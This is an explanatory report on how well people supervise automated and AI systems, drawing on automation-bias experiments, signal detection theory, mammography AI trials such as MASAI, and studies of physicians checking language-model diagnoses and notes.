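# Human supervision of AI outputs in healthcare, aviation and content moderation

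## What it means to supervise an automated system

Human supervision of automated systems means having a person check what software produces and correct, reject or stop it when it is wrong. Laws and policy papers usually call this human oversight. In healthcare, software marks suspicious areas on mammograms, drafts clinical notes and recommends whether an insurer should pay for treatment. Airliners fly most of a route on autopilot, and air traffic staff use programs that propose reroutes and sound warnings. Social media companies run users' posts through classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as "violates the rules" and "does not violate the rules". All three fields rely on human supervisors to catch the software's errors.

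Much of the automation in aviation follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, while most newer systems in hospitals and content moderation learned their behaviour from data. Supervising either kind is much the same job, and a good deal of what psychologists know about it comes from research in cockpit simulators and industrial control rooms, some of it decades older than present-day AI.

Assigning a person to supervise an automated system does not guarantee effective oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, considers oversight effective only where the person's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Approval by someone who lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise is nominal review, though it can look identical to effective oversight on paper.

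### The supervisor's task

Supervising an automated system has four steps: notice that something may be wrong, diagnose it, decide whether to go against the software, and act. For example, a doctor may notice a faint shadow on a chest X-ray that her software has rated as normal. She has to work out whether it is a fold of skin, a flaw in the image or a growth that the software missed. If she thinks it is a growth, she can override the software, replacing its decision with her own, or she can escalate, which means passing the case to someone with more authority or expertise. She also has to change the report before the patient goes home untreated, which she can do only if the hospital's system lets her amend the result.

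*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention. Under this framework, the person monitoring should know the state of the system and its surroundings, the risks, which interventions are available, and what those interventions are likely to cause. Someone who has correctly diagnosed a problem still has good reason to hesitate if they do not know what will happen after the software stops. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the usual candidates for the job as experts in the field, who can judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight specialists, who are trained in how AI systems fail.

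Organisations place human supervisors at different points in the process. Some require a person to approve each output before it takes effect, as when a doctor signs a note that software drafted. Others let the software act while a person watches and steps in when needed, as pilots do with an autopilot. Still others let the software act alone and have reviewers audit a sample of its decisions later, as a platform might do with removed posts.

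People can supervise an automated system by approving each output, watching the system as it runs, or auditing its decisions afterwards, and each method has a weakness. Approval covers every case, but reviewers have less time for each one as volume grows, and ten seconds per file is close to review in name only. Watching spares people the routine work but leaves them with long uneventful stretches, after which they may have to step in within seconds. Auditing comes too late for anyone the error harmed, but unlike the other two methods, careful re-examination of a random sample can show how many errors nobody noticed at the time.

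### What the early experiments found

How well people catch a machine's failures depends partly on how consistently the machine performs. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people, across two experiments, fly a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the variable one.

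Parasuraman and his co-authors called the effect complacency. The word here means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants, usually after it has long worked well. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently however reliable the automated routine was, which suggests that laziness was not the cause. The lapse appeared when they had other things to do, as pilots and ward doctors normally do. The experimenters measured detection and inferred the drop in checking from it.

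Automation bias is the related tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. It produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion despite contradicting evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment that separates them. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed others when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. There were 100 events that required a response, spread over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.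 Skitka's team told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted them, and 23% followed all six. They underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, so off-loading responsibility may have done more harm than overestimating the aid.

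Aviation Today (2000), a trade magazine, wrote that the result should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. That concern is reasonable for the events the aid got wrong, but over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged more correct responses than students without it (88.67 against 83.68). The aid handled 88 of the events correctly, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The aided students also had perfectly accurate gauges, yet they averaged less than one point more than that.

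The students were not pilots and had only minutes of practice. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, whose instruments are computer screens, fly scenarios with similar opportunities for error. Imposing accountability demands on the pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and perhaps careful pilots are simply more likely to feel accountable. When pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so investigators should be cautious about relying on a supervisor's memory of having checked.

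Skitka's team tested whether a second crew member would reduce errors among 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in crews of two, where the co-pilot helped to monitor while doing multiplication problems. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors out of six, and neither the second crew member, the prompt nor any form of training changed that number significantly. Only teaching students about the two kinds of error, and how to prevent them, reliably reduced commission errors. Students taught this way made 2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions. Those told only that they must verify everything averaged 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement.

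### Bainbridge's ironies

Ten years before the complacency experiments, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that such trouble follows from the way engineers divide the work. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew mainly on process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes handling abnormal situations.

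Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need to take over when something goes wrong. Skills fade with disuse, and Bainbridge pointed out that a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, just when the process needs unusual handling. Monitoring also leaves operators with less knowledge of the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring and must act quickly lacks that knowledge. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

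Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarm system has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

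Bainbridge argued that an operator who must check a computer's decisions has an impossible task. A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator and can consider more factors more quickly. The operator therefore cannot retrace those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

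Some of these arguments are weaker than others. Participants in the 1993 experiments monitored very well when they had nothing else to do, although their sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about the limit Bainbridge gave. The impossible-task argument also assumes that the computer is better in every case. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) repeats the criticism for AI systems, many of which companies build to outperform experts, but it also cites cases in which operators caught the machine's errors and calls the research results mixed. A supervisor who is less accurate overall can still help if she and the software make mistakes on different cases. For example, a content reviewer may spot sarcasm that a classifier misses. She then needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the system as much as its accuracy on each kind of case justifies, so she has to know which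 kinds it gets wrong.

### Catching errors as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, to separate how well a supervisor can tell wrong outputs from correct ones from how readily she challenges an output. In this model, every output leaves her with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, since some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. She challenges any output that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion. The distance between the two groups measures how well she can tell them apart, and the threshold she has set measures how readily she challenges.

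Two observable rates give the answers. The hit rate, H, is the share of the system's errors that the supervisor catches. A false challenge is her rejection of an output that was correct, and F is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. The function z (the inverse of the normal distribution function) converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645. Then:

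d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The sensitivity d′ measures how well the supervisor tells wrong outputs from right ones, and it is zero if she challenges both at the same rate. The criterion c is her threshold for challenging an output. It is positive if she is reluctant to challenge and negative if she challenges readily.

Langer and his co-authors count unfair outputs as errors, along with inaccurate ones. The same formulas apply, but somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can tell which outputs were errors, so H and F can't be calculated.

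Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% are wrong. A supervisor with H = 80% and F = 5% has a d′ of 2.49 and a c of 0.40. She catches 80 of the 100 errors but also challenges 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so only about 14% of her challenges are right. The table also shows what happens when errors are ten times rarer, and when the supervisor raises her threshold, c, to 1.0 with the same d′. Raising the threshold lowers her hit rate to about 60% and her false-challenge rate to about 1.2%.

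| Share of outputs wrong | Criterion c | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs challenged | Challenges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.40 | 8 | 2 | about 500 | under 2% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 60 | 40 | about 123 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 6 | 4 | about 124 | 5% |

When a supervisor in the second row speaks up, she is wrong more than 98 times out of 100. Her colleagues will tire of the false alarms, and she may well tire of them too. Raising the threshold reduces them, but at 1% it also doubles the number of missed errors.

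Overall accuracy hides that downside. With 1% of outputs wrong, the supervisor is right about 94.9% of outputs at the lower threshold and 98.4% at the higher one, while someone who approves everything without looking is right about 99%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that AI aids with results that look identical can lead people to make different patterns of errors, and it argues for measuring sensitivity and criterion separately.

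The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the standard version of the model, the best c satisfies c × d′ = ln(R × K), where R is the ratio of correct to wrong outputs and K is the harm of a false challenge divided by the harm of a miss. If 1% of outputs are wrong, R is 99. A threshold of 0.40 is then best if a missed error is about 36 times as bad as a false challenge, and a threshold of 1.0 is best if it is about 8 times as bad. Few employers state such a ratio, but supervisors still settle on one under pressure from workload and complaints.

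### When errors are rare

Prevalence is the share of checked items that contain an error, or whatever else someone is looking for. In the table, the supervisor's hit rate stays the same as prevalence drops, but real people's hit rates fall. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people searching images are far worse at finding a target when it seldom appears. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled the miss rate.

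Real-world work is at the low end of that range. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening. Training does not prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport security officers, and drivers looking for road hazards. The effect also seems to depend on how often each particular item appears. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

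When targets are rare, people miss more of them mostly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with 1–30% targets to one with 40–60%. When targets were rare, the criterion, or threshold for reporting a target, rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction because smaller studies reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias, and because the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

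Some of this shift is reasonable. If the supervisor in the worked example still regards a miss as 36 times worse than a false challenge, and prevalence drops from 1% to 0.1%, her best threshold under the formula is about 1.33. She would then catch about 46% of errors, down from 80%, even though she is as able and conscientious as before. These studies tested people searching images, so applying them to the supervision of software is an analogy, though a close one when a doctor reviews scans that software has already read. If the analogy holds, improving the software can by itself lower the share of remaining errors that people catch.

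In some experiments, participants learn after each trial whether they were right. In the pooled data, this feedback was associated with a larger shift in the criterion, presumably because participants kept learning that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues therefore caution that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect for workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift even reverses, and people start to count borderline items as members of the category that has become rare. A content reviewer in that position might challenge more items as violations become rarer.

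Most remedies have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Detection of rare targets improved only when they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, but false alarms also increased. Applying this method to a live automated system would mean planting errors for the supervisor to find. In 1983, Bainbridge considered artificially raising the rate of computer failures but thought it a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system.

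## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

In breast screening, radiologists look for a disease that only a few women in every thousand have. Cancer registries later show which women had it, so researchers can measure fairly well how radiologists do with AI's help. Their results seem to conflict. In experiments, radiologists did far worse when the software was wrong, but in a Swedish trial of over 105,000 women, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those working without it.

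### Who reads each image

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The readers decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, and they can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Double reading finds only a few more cancers than single reading, with 0.44 more per 1,000 women in a meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. German radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most without signs of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Many countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain double reading.

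Both readers miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one due. In retrospective studies that Lång and her co-authors cite, about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, describe three ways of adding AI. The software can replace one of the two readers, sort examinations by risk, or advise a radiologist while she reads. If it replaces a reader, the remaining radiologist makes her own assessment, and colleagues settle any disagreement. If the software misses a cancer, only one radiologist has a chance to spot it instead of two. Some researchers have instead added the software as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a version in which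 two radiologists read without seeing the software's result, and a consensus meeting looks at anything that only the software flagged. A miss by the software doesn't make the radiologists less likely to find the cancer, but this arrangement saves no reading time.

The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used AI both to sort examinations and to advise radiologists. Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at these images first without the marks and then with them, but they could see the risk score from the start. They had instructions to recall the 1% of women rated at highest risk unless the finding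 was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists in the trial made every recall decision, so they could still catch false alarms. Cancers with low scores were at greater risk of being missed, because only one radiologist read those mammograms, and she saw a reassuring score and, if it was below 8, no marks to guide her. In earlier retrospective studies of the same software version, 87–90% of the cancers that screening had found scored 10, so perhaps one in ten would have had a single reader.

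That reader may also tend to miss the same cancers as the software. In *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, a program outlined 100 of 120 cancers, including about 89% of the 105 that both radiologists had found but only 47% of the 15 that one of them had missed. Fifteen cancers is a small sample, but an overlap like this would limit how many of the software's misses the reader can catch.

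### What happens when the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues were the first to demonstrate automation bias with AI experimentally in this field. They had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

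More experienced radiologists did better when the AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, but even the very experienced got more than half of these cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones, who averaged more than 15 years in the job.

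The size of the effect can't be generalized to clinics. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than real systems make, and that no patient depended on the answers. Because the radiologists had a suggestion for every image, the experiment compares good advice with bad advice and doesn't measure how well they would have rated the 12 misleading cases without advice. A wrong BI-RADS category also isn't necessarily a missed cancer.

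The experiment in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) fills some of these gaps. Ten screening readers from the British National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. Forty of the cases were cancers, 14 of which the AI had missed, and 20 were normal, 14 of which it had wrongly marked.

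On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six for a typical reader. These were omission errors, and the readers had found many of the same cancers unaided six weeks earlier.

By contrast, readers did better with AI on the normal cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers flagged when they read it alone. Only two flagged it after seeing the AI's three marks. The marks scored 35%, 35% and 10%, so perhaps the low scores reassured readers more than the marks alarmed them. Readers recalled fewer women in both groups when they used AI, which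 looks like a higher threshold for recall as much as obedience to the software.

Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI or a human. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold it wrongly flagged more healthy women. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. In ordinary double reading, a wrong first assessment may also mislead the second radiologist when they can see it, as in the Swedish programme.

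### What eye-tracking adds

A radiologist can miss a visible cancer because she never looked at it, or because she looked at it and decided it was harmless. Her report is the same in both cases, but an eye tracker can distinguish them by recording where she looks and for how long. This helps in choosing a remedy, because a radiologist who stops searching too soon needs a reason to keep looking, while one who sees the cancer and dismisses it needs better judgement or more confidence in the judgement she has.

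Taib and his co-authors found signs that readers searched less with AI. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without it.

These changes are small compared with a 32-point drop in sensitivity. Both figures also cover the whole case rather than the time readers spent on the lesion, so a reader could have made fewer fixations and still looked straight at the cancer. The measurements make it plausible that readers searched less, but they don't show how many of the missed cancers readers never looked at.

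Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. That is puzzling, because radiologists don't know when the AI is wrong. An unmarked image is equally reassuring whether the breast is healthy or the AI has missed something. The most likely explanation is that the set had only six normal cases that the AI had correctly left unmarked, too few to reveal a small change. The researchers listed this as a limitation, along with the radiologists' limited experience with AI.

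An earlier eye-tracking study shows how the same habit can help. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* compared how 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms with and without AI. The AI improved their accuracy and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas more than on the entire breast, according to RSNA (2025). This is efficient if the software has marked the right place, but a cancer elsewhere in the breast gets less attention.

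If readers search less once they have seen the AI's result, the obvious precaution is to have them search first. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI output and to keep a one-line record of every disagreement. MASAI's rule that readers first read without marks partly does this, although the visible risk score weakens it. Dratsch suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, but imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference in cockpit experiments by Mosier and her colleagues.

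### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read the images for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the detection rates Sánchez gives for the full trial.

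| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found about 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) without sending more healthy women for tests, while doing 44% fewer readings. In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the comparison group.

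The result for interval cancers is more modest. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening would not produce over 20% more of them, the same limit given in its public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021). The observed rate was 12% lower with AI (roughly 82 women, compared with 93 in the other group), but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target narrowly, and it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

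Detection and sensitivity can also rise because screening finds more cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). In the interim analysis, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers (ones that have not spread into surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without it. They also found more invasive cancers with AI, 184 compared with 165. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers in the full trial were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and it takes this as a sign of real benefit. Sánchez is more cautious because none of the trial's analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome.

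### Why the results can both be true

The experiments measured what happens to readers when the AI errs, while MASAI measured the combined effect of all its outputs, right and wrong. Suppose that AI misses a share m of cancers, that radiologists' detection of those cancers falls by L percentage points when they use it, and that their detection of the other cancers rises by G points. Then:

change in overall sensitivity = (1 − m) × G − m × L

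In the NHS experiment, L was a drop of 32 points and the AI had missed 35% of the cancers, so readers would have needed to gain about 17 points on the rest to break even. With the same L, if the AI missed only 10%, a gain of less than 4 points would be enough, so the average can improve despite a large loss on a few cases. The true share in a screening programme is hard to determine, and 10% may be too low. In the retrospective studies of Transpara, only 45% of interval cancers scored 10, although some interval cancers could not have been seen on the mammogram.

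Radiologists also read mammograms differently when a test set contains an unusually high share of cancers. Al-Bazzaz and her co-authors had three breast radiologists double-read 758 old screening mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and later with it. They compared the results with the decisions other radiologists had made on the same images during routine screening.

The original readers had caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists, without AI, caught 81% and cleared only 67%. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the set, but they apparently noticed that it was common and became more willing to recall women. People make the opposite shift when targets are rare. With AI, the radiologists caught 75% and cleared 86%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it.

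The radiologists found a net 23 fewer cancers with AI, but they became better at telling cancers from healthy breasts. By the signal detection formulas, their d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. Their criterion c also rose, from about −0.2 to 0.2, which means they became more reluctant to recall women. The researchers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the AI moved the radiologists back towards that threshold. Some of the drop in the NHS experiment could have a similar cause, since two-thirds of its cases were cancers and its readers also recalled fewer healthy women with AI.

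Although the experiments overstate how often AI misleads radiologists, they may understate how easily a radiologist is misled when the AI is wrong. In the NHS test set, nearly one case in four was a cancer that the AI had missed. In a programme with MASAI's cancer rates and software that misses a tenth of cancers, a radiologist would read well over 1,000 examinations between such cases. After weeks of seeing the software perform well, she would be less likely to catch the missed cancer, because of both complacency and the prevalence effect.

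### What MASAI cannot show about the AI's misses

The researchers never ran the AI software on the control group's mammograms, so they cannot identify the cancers in that group that it would have scored low and count how many of them two unaided radiologists caught. That comparison would be the real-world counterpart of the NHS experiment. Without it, they cannot rule out that AI-supported screening misses some cancers that double reading would have found and makes up for them by finding others.

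Interval cancers give only indirect evidence of such misses, because the interval cancer rate does not distinguish them from cancers that escaped screening for other reasons. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that a cancer may escape screening because it grew quickly after the mammogram, mammography could not reveal it, or the radiologist missed it.

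MASAI also tested risk scores, marks, fewer double readings and the rule about recalling the top 1% together, so the trial can't show which of them produced the extra detections. Some may owe more to the recall rule than to radiologists' judgement in checking the software. The same radiologists read for both groups, so if using AI caused a lasting loss of skill in unaided reading, as one study reported in colonoscopy, it would have lowered the control group's results and made AI look better by comparison.

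Researchers could learn more by re-examining the mammograms taken before interval cancers were diagnosed. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, did this for 429 women whose interval cancers predated the trial. Two experienced radiologists judged whether the cancer had been visible on each woman's previous mammogram and checked whether the AI had located it. Using the same method on the roughly 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group would show how many were visible but received a low AI score and were then missed by the single radiologist who read the mammogram.

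An update to the AI software or the mammography machine can change which cancers the AI misses. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook such a change once they are used to an AI that performs well. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

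## Doctors checking the diagnoses and notes of language models

Language models are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that write answers, notes or judgements. Doctors use them to suggest diagnoses, summarise hospital letters and draft replies to patients, usually on the understanding that a clinician will read the text before anyone acts on it. Most tests of how well clinicians check this text use planted errors, as the mammography experiments did, but researchers in Kenya have also run a large trial with real patients.

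### Why text is hard to check

A doctor checking a language model's summary may have only the text in front of her. To tell whether a statement is right, she has to remember or go back to the evidence, which is in a past conversation or a letter stored elsewhere. By contrast, when mammography software marks a spot, the radiologist knows where to look and has the whole image in front of her.

Most statements in a model's note will be right, which makes the wrong ones harder to find. Suppose a note has 40 statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. About a third of notes will then contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%), but a doctor checking line by line will confirm, on average, 99 statements for every error she meets. People searching images tend to miss targets that rare. Checking every line against its source could also take as long as writing the note.

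A wrong statement can read as well as a right one, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. An AI scribe, a program that writes notes from consultations, dropped the word "null", and the patient was told the opposite of the result. The shortened phrase looks normal to anyone who has not seen the original.

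A doctor can catch a false statement in a model's text, such as one created by a dropped word, but if the model fails to suggest a test, she has to think of it herself. Such omissions may cause most of the harm. Omitted tests and treatments made up 76.6% of the severely harmful errors that language models made in a Stanford study, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*.

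### Diagnoses with planted errors

Between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual references. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Half received error-free recommendations for every case, while the other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

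Three other physicians, who did not know which group anyone was in, graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

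Those averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the gap in the other three cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the advice affected only those who read it, the gap among them was closer to 40 points. By the same reasoning, physicians still put the right diagnosis first in over half of the cases with flawed advice.

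Because both groups had AI advice, the trial doesn't measure how the physicians would have done alone. The 28 points are the gain G from sound advice plus the loss L from flawed advice. By the formula used for mammography, a model that is wrong in a share m of cases helps on average if G is greater than 28 × m. A model that is wrong in 10% of cases would help on average if sound advice improved scores by more than about 3 points. At the trial's error rate of 50%, sound advice would have to improve scores by more than 14 points.

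The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have reduced commission errors somewhat, but it did not eliminate them.

Far larger effects are possible: when AI advice favoured a harmful option, 225 physicians working through written neurocritical-care cases made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound, according to an account of an unreviewed 2026 preprint by Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*

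### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

The Lahore group next tested a way to make doctors more suspicious of AI recommendations that were likely to be wrong (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, preprint, June 2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The ratings and lights were based on the average assessment of three language models from different families.

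Physicians who had the reminder and the lights scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the difference in scores between sound and flawed advice in the 2025 trial, although the comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and participants. The true benefit could be very small, since the interval starts at 1.4 points.

The physicians saw the reminder and the lights together, so the trial can't separate their effects. An accurate light that differs from case to case can help a doctor tell wrong recommendations from right ones, whereas a general reminder applies equally to every recommendation and can only change how readily she challenges advice. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so if the benefit came mainly from the reminder, doctors might reject more good advice when errors are rarer.

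The lights may also have worked better on planted errors than they would on the model's own. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists GPT-5.1 itself as one of the three rating models. A model may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into its answer, but it may well rate its own misdiagnosis highly. The two other models can correct this only if they don't share the mistake. A green light on a wrong diagnosis gives the doctor false reassurance from a second automated system.

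### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors might learn from experience when to distrust an AI system if they could see what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, with two online experiments of 105 and 118 physicians. The AI was fictitious and only sorted patients into two groups, so the results concern trust in an automated classification more than the difficulty of reading text.

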